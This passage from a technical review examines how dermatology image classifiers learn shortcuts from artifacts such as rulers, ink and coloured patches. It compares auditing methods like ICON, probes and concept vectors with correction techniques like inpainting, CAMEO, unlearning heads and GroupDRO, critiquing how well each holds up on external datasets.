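Rane and colleagues compared ICON with linear probes and two kinds of concept vector. A linear probe predicts from a layer's activations whether an artifact is present, and its score is how well it predicts. One kind of concept vector comes from a linear separator, as in TCAV, and the other is the difference between the average activations with and without the artifact. The researchers used each method to score nine artifacts and nine diagnostic classes, then divided every score by the method's total, so an even split would give each of the 18 items 5.6%.

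They ran two tests in which the correct score in the last two layers was zero. In one, they audited the network trained on images without rings, using images with rings on 10% to 90% of the melanomas. In the other, they audited the 40% network while adding a timestamp, which no training image had contained, to a growing share of the test images with rings.

| | Ring | Timestamp |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation in the audit images | 0.30 to 0.94, with melanoma | 0.32 to 0.95, with the ring |
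| Linear probe | Rose to as much as 12% | Rose with the correlation |
| Concept vector from a separator | Stayed high, no steady trend | Jumped between 0.5% and 11% |
| Concept vector from averages | Stayed high, no steady trend | About 9% |
| ICON | Under 1% | Under 1% |

The networks did not change during either test. Only the audit images did, so the rising probe scores came from the audit images.

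An invented example shows how this happens. An auditor has 100 melanomas, 100 nevi and a network that has never seen a ring. One number in the network's last hidden layer is 1 for every melanoma and 0 for every nevus, whether or not the image has a ring. The auditor adds a ring to 80 of the melanomas. A probe that answers "ring" whenever the number is 1 is right about the 80 melanomas with rings and all 100 nevi, or 180 of 200 images. Its Cohen's kappa, the score that Rane and colleagues used, is 0.8. If the auditor had added rings to only 10 melanomas, the best probe using this number would have answered "no ring" for every image, and its kappa would have been 0.

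Concept vectors fail for the same reason. The number averages 1 over the images with rings and 0.17 over the 120 without, so the network's melanoma score rises along a vector from ringless to ringed images, and the auditor wrongly concludes that the network uses rings.

### How ICON divides up a layer

Instead of testing each artifact separately, ICON estimates how much of the variation in a layer's numbers each one explains when the others and the diagnosis are also available. It has two steps:

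1. Partial least squares finds a weighted mix of the labels (artifacts and diagnoses) and a weighted mix of the layer's numbers that vary together as much as possible. If *H* holds the layer's numbers and *C* the labels, with one row per image, it chooses weights *u* and *v* of length 1 to maximise Cov(*Hu*, *Cv*). It subtracts what this pair of mixes explains and looks for another pair, stopping when a new one adds less than 1% of the total squared covariance.
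2. Sequential sums of squares divide the variation in each pair among the original labels. ICON sorts the labels by their squared weight in *v* and adds them to a regression one at a time, largest first. Each label gets credit only for the variation that the labels before it left unexplained.

ICON adds up each label's credit over all the pairs and expresses it as a share of the layer's total variance. The shares and the unexplained rest always add up to 1:

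Σₖ share(label *k*) + unexplained share = 1.

In the example, the hidden number has a correlation of 1 with the diagnosis and 0.82 with the ring. The diagnosis therefore goes first and explains all the variance, leaving none for the ring. If the ring had gone first, it would have received 0.82², or 67%. If the network had responded only to rings, the ring would have had the higher correlation and received all the credit.

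### Whether ICON finds a ring that the network does use

To test this, Rane and colleagues audited all ten networks on the same images, with rings on 10% of the melanomas. The ring's share of the score in the output layer rose from about 0% for the network trained without rings to 43% for the 90% network.

ICON's scores are comparable between layers, which helps to distinguish what a network encodes from what it uses. The early layers of both the 0% and the 40% network encoded the ring because it was visible in the images. The 0% network had discarded the ring by the fourth layer before the output, while in the 40% network the ring kept a large share up to the output.

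The 43% is a share of the output variance that the labels explain, not of the total. For the 40% network, the labels left about 42% of the variance unexplained. If the figure was similar for the 90% network, the ring accounted for about a quarter of the total variance. In the hidden layers, the unexplained share was around 80% or more, so the labels don't account for most of what these layers compute.

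The team also tested ICON on computer-drawn images in which they controlled every cause. They trained 90 networks and defined 100 concepts, only 15 of which affected the images. They measured error as the total variation distance, which is 0 if a method divides importance among the concepts correctly and 1 if it assigns all of it to the wrong ones. ICON's error was 0.34 and 0.22 in the two hidden layers they examined, compared with 0.52 and 0.39 for the best of seven alternatives. At the output, a simpler regression had a slightly lower error than ICON (0.14 against 0.15).

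An error of 0.34 means ICON assigned about a third of the importance to the wrong concepts. Its advantage over the probes and concept vectors is somewhat uncertain, because their scores do not measure variance, so part of their error comes from a difference in scale.

### What ICON can miss

Giving shared credit to the strongest label prevents false alarms, but it can hide a real shortcut. Suppose the hidden number in the example goes up by 1 if the lesion is a melanoma and by another 1 if there is a ring. The network uses both equally, but ICON gives the diagnosis 91% and the ring 9%, because the two nearly coincide in the audit images. Rane and colleagues showed that ICON avoids false alarms when the ring's correlation with melanoma is 0.94, but they tested whether it finds a learned ring only on images where that correlation was 0.30.

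Like concept vectors, ICON assumes that a layer encodes each artifact linearly. The unexplained share includes the effects of anything encoded in another way and of any artifact without a label, and ICON cannot separate the two.

The need for labels is a practical problem, although about 250 labelled images were enough for a stable result in the simulations. ICON's audit images are a tenth of the collection, so they probably include about 26 of the 260 rulers and 18 of the 184 patches that Pahde labelled.

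Rane and colleagues assumed that the correct answer is zero, reasoning that a network cannot rely on a ring it never saw in training. But a network might still react to an unfamiliar black ring, which would count as reliance in the strict sense. Scoring each test image with and without the ring would show whether it does.

ICON does not alter the images, so the team recommends confirming its results with other tests. In one case, ICON suggested that a network predicting binge drinking from brain scans relied on the person's sex. To check this, the team retrained the network on data in which sex was no longer correlated with drinking, and its accuracy fell from 60.0% to 53.3%, close to the 50% expected by chance.

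### Concept vectors against a known direction

Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, used planted artifacts to check the direction of concept vectors. They put a timestamp on 1% of the melanoma images in ISIC 2019 (about 45). Because they could make the same image with and without a timestamp, they could measure how the timestamp changed the activations and compare that change with the concept vector.

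In all 13 convolutional layers of a VGG-16, concept vectors from average activations were closer to the true direction than vectors from a linear separator. But the separator was better at telling images with timestamps from images without them, since it also uses unrelated features that help separate the two groups. Several skin studies have judged concept vectors by their separators' accuracy, which may lead an auditor to prefer the worse vector.

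This kind of vector, computed from averages, gave false alarms in Rane and colleagues' tests. It is less affected by unrelated variation in the activations, but if nearly every image with a ring shows a melanoma, the difference between the averages also includes the difference between melanomas and other lesions.

Rahman and colleagues found false alarms from TCAV without planting anything in the images. The strongest TCAV effect in a network trained on shuffled diagnoses was 83% as large as the typical figure for real melanoma classifiers, above the 25% limit they had set in advance.

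Their control for the blue-white veil was flawed because its training images were chosen using unreliable labels. The counterfactual audit failed on this control, but TCAV passed because its example images of veils were chosen using the same labels. A control with a supposedly known answer can therefore mislead when the method being tested relies on the same faulty labels.

### Screening a dataset before training

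A planted artifact can also test methods that look for possible shortcuts before anyone trains a classifier. *Data AUDIT* (Pavlak, Drenkow and colleagues, 2023) gives two scores to each attribute of a dataset, such as the presence of a ruler. *Utility* measures how much the attribute reveals about the diagnosis, and *detectability* measures how well a network can recognise it in the image. An attribute with no medical relevance is a likely shortcut if both scores are high.

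Utility is the mutual information between attribute *A* and diagnosis *Y*:

MI(*A*; *Y*) = H(*Y*) − H(*Y* | *A*).

H(*Y*) is the uncertainty about the diagnosis in bits, and H(*Y* | *A*) is the uncertainty that remains once the attribute is known. In the earlier invented collection, with rulers beside 80 of 200 melanomas and 80 of 800 nevi, knowing whether a ruler is present reduces the uncertainty by 9%, from 0.722 to 0.657 bits.

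The team measured detectability by training networks to predict the attribute from the image. They used three-fold cross-validation, so every prediction came from a network that had not been trained on that image. They then calculated how much information the predictions gave about the true attribute among images with the same diagnosis.

They showed why the diagnosis matters by testing for an artifact that did not exist. They left the HAM10000 images unchanged but labelled some as having the artifact, more often the malignant ones. A network trained to find it did well above chance, because it could recognise malignant lesions and guess that they had the label. When the team compared only images with the same diagnosis, the artifact's detectability was indistinguishable from zero. Linear probes gave the same kind of false alarm about the ring.

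The correction reduced the test's sensitivity only slightly. The team added random noise to some images, and networks detected it perfectly down to a standard deviation of 0.05. At 0.01, their AUROC was 0.71, and the corrected test still flagged the noise. At 0.001, the networks did little better than guessing, and the test did not flag the noise.

The scores also helped predict how much damage a shortcut could do. Pavlak and colleagues planted artifacts such as image compression, trained classifiers, and tested them on images in which every benign lesion had the artifact and no malignant one did. With a clearly visible artifact, the AUROC fell below 0.5 as utility rose. Among artifacts with equal utility, the more detectable ones generally did more harm. The screening missed 4 of 36 combinations of artifact and bias. All four involved very mild compression, which hardly changed the AUROC.

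Among the natural attributes of HAM10000, the team ranked image source as the greatest concern, followed by skin type, rulers and violet ink. The skin type result is doubtful because these images may show no dark skin.

Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues extended the method to text and tables and applied it to ISIC 2019 in *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (2025). Both scores have a maximum of 1.

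| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year of the image | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Original image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Original image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Patient's age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Body site | 0.012 | 0.169 |
| Patient's sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

The three most worrying attributes are not objects in the picture. Networks could infer the year and original image size even though the team had resized every image to 224 by 224 pixels, and both attributes can reveal the camera or the hospital. The zero for skin colour does not show that classifiers treat skin tones equally, because the collection has almost no images of dark skin.

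To estimate how much harm the natural attributes could cause, the team planted a fully visible artifact with the same utility and reversed its association with the diagnosis in the test images. The AUROC fell by about 0.2. That is a rough upper limit, because real attributes are harder to detect and their association with the diagnosis is unlikely to be completely reversed in a hospital's images.

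### From planted rings to real rulers

Planted artifacts can have much larger effects than natural ones. Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues put their timestamp on every test image and, separately, pasted natural coloured patches into every one.

| Network | Unaltered images | Timestamp on every image | Patch on every image |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 84% | 54% | 79% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 87% | 55% | 82% |

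The timestamp did more damage, although it had appeared on only about 45 images and Pahde had labelled 184 with patches. The comparison exaggerates the difference somewhat, because patches push predictions towards "nevus", the most common diagnosis, and many predictions therefore stay correct. Still, a method that easily finds the planted timestamp could miss a natural patch.

A planted artifact is also easier to separate from signs of disease than a real one. Researchers can add a ring to randomly chosen melanoma images, so among melanomas the ring is not linked to lesion size, hospital or camera. Real rulers may be linked to all three, and patches appear with children's moles. Researchers have not tested ICON's rule of crediting the strongest label on skin images that have this kind of overlap and a known answer.

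*Dermoscopic Dark Corner Artifacts Removal* reports that Nauta and colleagues (2022) trained a VGG-16 on data they had arranged so that real coloured patches appeared only on benign images. They then inserted patches into images without them and used a program to paint over existing ones. The patches made the network less accurate, and its most serious errors were misclassified melanomas. This design tests reliance directly while keeping the natural appearance of the patches.

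A harder planted test could imitate rulers as they occur in clinics. Researchers could paste several ruler designs at varying positions into a few percent of the training images, mostly beside large lesions and mostly in images from one hospital. They could then check whether ICON, a probe or a concept vector distinguishes the ruler from the lesion's size and the hospital.

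## Corrections, and whether they held on images from elsewhere

Researchers have tried to remove shortcuts by changing the image, the mix of training images, the training procedure or the finished network. Most of the corrections below helped on trap splits or paired images, but few helped consistently on images from elsewhere.

### Removing the artifact from the image

In the Heidelberg ink test, cropping the images by hand reduced false alarms among 107 nevi from 58 to 3. Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei point out that an experienced dermatologist has to do the cropping, to avoid cutting away something important, which makes it slow and expensive.

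Segmentation automates this by outlining the lesion and erasing everything else. Bissoto and colleagues tested this in 2020 by replacing the background of each image with the average training image. When they trained and tested an Inceptionv4 on such images, its AUROC fell from 0.863 to 0.815 on ISIC images and from 0.835 to 0.771 on the *Interactive Atlas of Dermoscopy*.

The loss on ISIC images could simply come from removing shortcuts. The larger loss on the atlas is harder to explain that way. As with the erased-lesion tests, the surrounding skin may contain real evidence, or the two collections may share a bias. Some of the loss on the atlas may also come from bad outlines, since a program drew them.

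Erasing the background cannot remove hair, gel bubbles or ruler ticks that lie on top of the lesion. Hair-removal programs look for thin dark lines and fill them in from the neighbouring skin, but other features look similar, so a program might also erase part of a lesion's pigment network. Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei tried to label rulers with a rule based on colour, but it failed, probably because hairs and rulers have similar pixel values.

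Painting out a single artifact leaves the rest of the skin in place. Nauta, Walsh and colleagues (2021), in *Uncovering and Correcting Shortcut Learning in Machine Learning Models*, did this for coloured patches. They collected 2,506 malignant and 19,298 benign ISIC images, with patches on 8,973 of the benign ones and none of the malignant ones. Their correction had four steps:

1. Train a VGG-16 on 80% of the images as they are.
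2. Take an inpainting network, which fills holes in pictures, and train it further on images without patches. The team cut random ellipses near the edges of these images, so the network learned to fill such holes with skin.
3. Mask the patches and let the inpainting network fill them. The team reused the masks from Rieger and colleagues' study but enlarged them, because some did not cover the whole patch and the inpainting network might have redrawn it from the leftover rim.
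4. Train the classifier again on the painted images.

Nauta and colleagues conclude that retraining on images with the patches painted over gives an unbiased classifier. Their patch-pasting test, which had shown that the uncorrected classifier relied on patches, used 361 of the 492 malignant test images because they discarded those in which a patch covered part of the lesion.

That conclusion covers patches only, and the test images came from the same archive as the training images. Painting over patches can also introduce a new shortcut. Only benign images had patches, so if the team painted only those images, any trace the inpainting network leaves is a new sign that an image is benign. The team checked that painting random ellipses into images without patches barely disturbed a classifier, but that classifier had never trained on painted images, so it could not have learned the trace.

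### Changing the mix of training images

A developer can delete the training images that contain an artifact. Rieger and colleagues' network trained without patch images did about as well as one trained on everything, but this discarded nearly half of the benign images. Balancing an artifact between diagnoses keeps more images, but it needs both benign and malignant examples with the artifact. No malignant image in that collection had a patch, so someone would have to make them. Generating whole new images is risky because generative models can amplify the biases in their training data, according to work by Mikołajczyk's team that Bissoto and colleagues cite.

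CAMEO, which stands for Class-Activation-Mapped Equitable Overlay, makes new training images by changing the skin around real lesions. Attia and Mukherjee built it to stop classifiers from using the tone of that skin. It works like this:

1. Train an EfficientNet-B4 on 774 melanomas and 774 other lesions from HAM10000, and compute two kinds of attribution map for each training image.
2. Add noise too faint to see and check whether the map changes. An unstable map is a poor guide to where the lesion is. Among 3,000 images, 744 had unstable maps.
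3. Erase the upper right corner of each map, where the ruler usually appears in HAM10000, and combine the two maps into an outline of the lesion.
4. Keep the pixels inside the outline and repaint the rest with textured synthetic skin of a random tone. Images with unstable maps get two repainted copies from a wider range of tones, and the others get one.
5. Train a new network on the original images and the repainted copies.

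With the correction, accuracy on ordinary HAM10000 test images went from 84.8% to 83.6%, a difference that was not statistically significant. When the team swapped the skin around test lesions for six other tones, 19.8% of the uncorrected network's answers changed, compared with 5.4% of the corrected network's. Across five training runs of each version, swapping the background lowered accuracy by an average of 8.2 points for the uncorrected network and 2.1 for the corrected one.

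Swapping backgrounds mattered more than the attribution maps or the skin tones. A version that used random backgrounds unlike any skin scored 81.6% on the swapped test images, compared with 81.0% for CAMEO. An early version that repainted with a flat colour scored 78.7% on ordinary images but only 56.4% on swapped ones. Attia and Mukherjee think the flat colour became a new shortcut.

The swapped test images also favour CAMEO, since the same program made them in the same way as the training copies. On the 100 real ISIC images of dark skin, which are a better test, the gain nearly disappears.

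| Network | Accuracy, 100 dark-skin images | AUROC, the 63 most like HAM10000 |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced training, uncorrected | 64.0% | 0.796 |
| Balanced training, CAMEO | 66.0% | 0.676 |
| Unbalanced training, uncorrected | 82.0% | 0.861 |
| Unbalanced training, CAMEO backgrounds on melanomas only | 63.0% | 0.726 |

The two-point gain on balanced data amounts to two images. Repainting the melanomas in the unbalanced data coincided with a loss of 19 points, perhaps because the network learned to associate synthetic skin with melanoma. On the 63 familiar images, CAMEO's accuracy was 79.4%, below the 81.0% and 85.7% of the uncorrected networks, though Attia and Mukherjee call it comparable or better. Their evidence supports the claim that CAMEO makes a classifier less sensitive to artificial changes of background, but not that it improves diagnosis on dark skin.

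### Penalising attention to an artifact

Instead of editing images, a developer can change what training rewards. Rieger and colleagues added a second penalty to the usual one:

total penalty = cross-entropy + λ × Σ |β(patch) − 0|.

Here β(patch) is the share of the network's output that comes from the patch's pixels, and its target value is 0. The weight λ sets how much the second penalty counts. To calculate β, the method splits the input into the patch and everything else, and carries the two parts separately through every layer. This takes much less memory than earlier methods that penalise gradients, because those need the gradient of a gradient.

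The team trained the last layers of a VGG-16 on their ISIC images and identified patches by colour. Each score is an average over three runs.

| Training | AUROC, all test images | AUROC, test images without patches |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.93 | 0.87 |
| Ordinary, patch images deleted | 0.93 | 0.88 |
| Penalty on gradients | 0.86 | 0.75 |
| Penalty on β | 0.94 | 0.89 |

The new penalty did best, though it beat deleting the patch images by only 0.01. The gradient penalty did badly, but memory limits had kept the team from tuning it properly.

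Neither test set includes a cancer with a patch beside it, because the archive has none. A network that still treated patches as a sign of "benign" could therefore score 0.94. Heat maps of test images did assign less importance to the patches after the correction. But the penalty relied on masks that Nauta and colleagues later found incomplete, so it missed parts of some patches. Pasting patches into malignant images, as Nauta's team did, would test the correction directly.

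### Unlearning heads, and a dispute about them

An unlearning head tries to stop the network from encoding an artifact at all. The network's early layers turn an image into features, and a main head turns the features into a diagnosis. A second, smaller head tries to tell from the same features whether there is, say, a ruler in the image. Training improves the ruler head as usual but reverses its signal to the early layers. If θ stands for the weights of the early layers and η for the step size, each step is

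θ ← θ − η (∂L(diagnosis)/∂θ − μ ∂L(ruler)/∂θ).

The minus sign in front of μ pushes the features to carry less information about the ruler, which is the core of a method called Learning Not to Learn. Another method, Turning a Blind Eye, instead trains the early layers with a confusion penalty. For a yes-or-no artifact, the penalty is −½ [log *p* + log(1 − *p*)], where *p* is the ruler head's probability that there is a ruler. It is lowest at *p* = 0.5, when the ruler head rates a ruler and no ruler as equally likely.

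In 2020, Bissoto and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on their trap split of ISIC 2018 images, with seven Learning Not to Learn heads, one per artifact, and μ = 0.3. On the trap test, its AUROC rose from 0.447 to 0.514, still about chance. On the atlas, it rose from 0.722 to 0.760 for dermoscopic images and from 0.658 to 0.682 for clinical ones. More training images, deeper heads and different attachment points did not help. The team concluded that such methods were not ready for skin lesions.

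In *Skin Deep Unlearning*, Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei objected that this didn't show which of the seven heads worked. Some might have made the others work less well, and Turning a Blind Eye might have done better than the one method tried. So they tested heads one at a time on an EfficientNet-B3, using training images they had skewed so that ink or rulers predicted melanoma. The table gives AUROCs on the Heidelberg lesions. The hybrid method combines the confusion penalty with reversed gradients.

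| Head | No ink | Ink | No ruler | Ruler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.990 | 0.902 | 0.999 | 0.831 |
| Learning Not to Learn | 0.991 | 0.957 | 0.997 | 0.874 |
| Turning a Blind Eye | 0.998 | 0.917 | 0.992 | 0.938 |
| Hybrid | 0.998 | 0.949 | 0.999 | 0.958 |

Every head reduced the harm. The best head for ink cut the loss from 0.088 to 0.034, and the best for rulers cut it from 0.168 to 0.041. The best method differed between artifacts, which supports the criticism of using one method for all seven. The corrections were incomplete, and rulers still lowered the hybrid's accuracy from 96.3% to 89.9% at a threshold of 0.5.

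These results are compatible with the 2020 ones. Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei gave each network one artifact that they had planted and carefully labelled, then tested it on the same artifact. The trap split reversed several artifacts together. They never reran the seven heads one at a time or with another method, so their suggestion that the heads interfered with one another remains a guess. It is plausible because some of their own pairs of heads did badly. With one pair, a ResNeXt-101 fell from 0.819 to 0.573 on the atlas's dermoscopic images.

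The 2020 paper concludes that unlearning improved only the results on clinical atlas images, but ResNet-18 improved more on dermoscopic images, by 0.038, which is well outside the spread between runs. There is no uncorrected version of the deeper ResNet-152 to compare with, so its scores can't show whether the heads helped.

Both sides' claims are weaker for images from elsewhere. Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei also trained six ResNeXt-101 networks on ISIC images that they had not skewed, using each of three methods with a single head for either ink or rulers. None of the six beat the uncorrected network's 0.819 on the atlas's dermoscopic images or its 0.768 on clinical photographs from the Asan Medical Centre in Seoul. All six beat it on MClass, a benchmark of 100 clinical photographs. So a head that removes most of the effect of rulers in paired images may not improve a classifier's accuracy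 at another hospital.

### Unlearning the camera and the skin tone

The same paper got better results with a head that targets the camera. The ISIC images carry no reliable record of the device, so Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei used each image's original size as a proxy. They tested each method on five networks and five test sets, for 25 comparisons per method. Turning a Blind Eye beat the uncorrected network in 18 of them, the hybrid in 16 and Learning Not to Learn in 10. With ResNeXt-101, Turning a Blind Eye raised the AUROC on the Korean photographs from 0.768 to 0.857 but barely changed it on the atlas's dermoscopic images (0.819 and 0.817). With ResNet-101, it made results worse on all five test sets.

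In *Detecting Melanoma Fairly*, Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei used the heads to reduce skin tone bias. Turning a Blind Eye improved the result on the atlas's clinical images by 14.8% over the uncorrected network, and every head helped on MClass. They suggest this could be evidence of less skin tone bias, since the test sets seem to include more dark skin than ISIC does. But the patch method they used to label skin tone mistakes dim lighting for dark skin, and ISIC has very few images of dark skin to learn from. The network may mostly have unlearned exposure rather than skin tone, which would also help on photographs from unfamiliar cameras.

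### Training for the worst group

Ordinary training lowers the average penalty over all images, so it can neglect a small group. In the invented collection with rulers beside 80 of 200 melanomas and 80 of 800 nevi, a network that relies on rulers does well on the 720 nevi without one and badly on the 80 nevi with one. The 80 hardly affect the average. Group-robust training instead minimises the penalty of whichever group is doing worst:

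minimise over θ: max over groups *g* of the average penalty in *g*.

In 2022, Bissoto and colleagues used GroupDRO to train a ResNet-50 on ISIC 2019 images. Each combination of the seven artifacts and the diagnosis formed a group, giving 2⁷ × 2 = 256 possible groups, of which over 90 contained training images. On the most biased trap split, GroupDRO raised the AUROC from 0.58 to 0.68.

They then added NoiseCrop, which changes only the test images. It outlines the lesion loosely, replaces everything else with random coloured noise, and enlarges the lesion to fill the frame, which also removes information about its size. With both steps the network reached 0.74, while another robust method that needs no groups reached only 0.59. Choosing GroupDRO's settings using the test images gave 0.77, so choosing them on biased validation images lowered the score relatively little.

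GroupDRO did worse than ordinary training on splits with little bias. The prompt-based methods of Yan and colleagues also did worse on mildly biased splits, but they did better on the most biased one.

The external results were mixed. Bissoto and colleagues plotted them without printing numbers:

- On PH2, GroupDRO alone beat ordinary training at every level of training bias.
- On PAD-UFES-20, a set of smartphone photographs, the version with NoiseCrop was consistently better.
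- On the atlas's clinical images, GroupDRO alone helped only when the training set was heavily biased.
- On the atlas's dermoscopic images, ordinary training was better, however biased the training set.

The team counts this as beating ordinary training on three of four test sets, but that count combines results from two versions of the method. The NoiseCrop version did worse than ordinary training on every set except PAD-UFES-20. A developer who had not seen a new hospital's images in advance could not have known which version to use.

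### Projecting a direction out of a finished network

Retraining is sometimes too expensive or impossible. If a concept vector *h* of length 1 points in the direction that stands for rulers inside a layer, someone can remove that direction from the activations *a* of each image:

*a′* = *a* − [*h* · (*a* − *m*)] *h*,

where *m* is the average activation of images without rulers. Afterwards every image has the same amount of "ruler" at that layer, namely the average of the ruler-free images, and the later layers work as before. Anders and colleagues and Pahde and colleagues had corrections of this kind in view when they fitted vectors for patches and other artifacts.

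The correction depends on an accurate vector. Rane and colleagues found that concept vectors can flag artifacts a network never learned, and this error does more harm in a correction than in an audit. In the invented network from the planted tests, one number is 1 for melanomas and 0 for nevi, and the vector for rings points along that number. Projecting out the vector sets the number to 0.17 for every image, so the network, which never used rings, can no longer recognise melanomas.

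Fitting the vector on melanomas alone avoids this, because the melanoma label is 1 with or without a ring and there is no difference to remove. Pasting the artifact into copies of the same images also avoids it, if the pasted artifact resembles the real one.

A concept bottleneck model is even simpler to edit because a developer can set the weight of the "purple ink" concept to zero, though ink could still affect the prediction through the score for "blue".

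### The corrections side by side

The table gives the AUROC before and after each correction, except for CAMEO, where it gives accuracy. An empty cell means there was no such test.

| Correction | Network and training images | Target | Same source | Trap split or altered images | Other sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background averaged out, Bissoto and colleagues | Inceptionv4, ISIC 2018 | Everything outside the lesion | 0.863 → 0.815 | 0.526 → 0.558 | Atlas 0.835 → 0.771 |
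| Penalty on β, Rieger and colleagues | VGG-16, ISIC | Patches | 0.93 → 0.94 | | |
| Seven unlearning heads, Bissoto and colleagues | ResNet-18, ISIC 2018 | Seven artifacts | | 0.447 → 0.514 | Atlas 0.722 → 0.760 |
| One unlearning head, Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei | EfficientNet-B3, skewed ISIC | Ink | | Inked lesions 0.902 → 0.957 | Heidelberg, no ink 0.990 → 0.991 |
| One hybrid head, Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei | EfficientNet-B3, skewed ISIC | Rulers | | Pasted rulers 0.831 → 0.958 | Heidelberg, no ruler 0.999 → 0.999 |
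| One confusion head, Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei | ResNeXt-101, ISIC | Camera | | | Atlas 0.819 → 0.817; Asan 0.768 → 0.857 |
| GroupDRO, Bissoto and colleagues | ResNet-50, ISIC 2019 | Seven artifacts | Lower | 0.58 → 0.68 | Better on PH2, mixed on the atlas |
| GroupDRO and NoiseCrop, Bissoto and colleagues | ResNet-50, ISIC 2019 | Seven artifacts and the background | Lower | 0.58 → 0.74 | Better on PAD-UFES-20, worse on the rest |
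| CAMEO, Attia and Mukherjee | EfficientNet-B4, HAM10000 | Surrounding skin | 84.8% → 83.6% | Swapped skin 74.5% → 81.5% | Dark skin 64.0% → 66.0% |

The atlas figures are for its dermoscopic images. The rows differ in network, training set and strength of bias, so they are not a ranking.

### Why a correction can pass the trap and fail elsewhere

For the ResNet-18 from 2020, replacing the background with the average image raised AUROC on the trap test from 0.447 to 0.624, far more than the unlearning heads did. But on the atlas's dermoscopic images, the same change lowered AUROC from 0.722 to 0.705.

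A trap split reverses the correlation between diagnosis and a fixed list of artifacts, and a correction trains the network to ignore that list, but images from other hospitals have other artifacts. Bissoto and colleagues inspected their external test sets and found that the corrections worked best where the artifacts matched those in the training images. PH2 has dark corners and PAD-UFES-20 has ink, both on the list. The atlas has few dark corners and a different style of ruler. The networks seem to have learned to avoid the artifacts they were trained on rather than to rely more on signs of disease.

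The trap split also draws its training and test images from the same clinics, cameras and patients, so a network can pass while still depending on a particular lens or colour balance. At a new hospital, the lens, the colour balance and the mix of diseases all change, as the mix of diseases did between Vienna and Barcelona. That may be why the camera heads helped on the Korean photographs but the ink and ruler heads did not.

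NoiseCrop discards the surrounding skin and the lesion's size, both of which may be useful evidence. Bissoto and colleagues suspect a different cause for its poor external results, which is that the uncorrected scores were too optimistic. Networks may rely on many weak background clues that nobody has labelled, and lose them when noise covers the background.

They think it unlikely that the noise confused the network, because NoiseCrop worked so well on the trap split. That argument is weak, because the large gain from hiding misleading artifacts on a trap split could easily outweigh some harm from the unfamiliar noise. On external images there is less to gain, so the harm would show. Training on noisy backgrounds as well as testing on them would separate the two explanations.

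Some of the external differences may be chance. The dermoscopic part of MClass has only 20 malignant and 80 benign images, so an AUROC of 0.85 has a standard error of about 0.06. The camera head raised ResNeXt-101's AUROC there from 0.853 to 0.908, a gain no larger than that standard error. Comparing two networks on the same images reduces the uncertainty somewhat. PH2 has only 40 melanomas, so its results are not much more precise. The dermoscopic MClass images also come from the ISIC archive, which makes them a weak test of performance on images from elsewhere.
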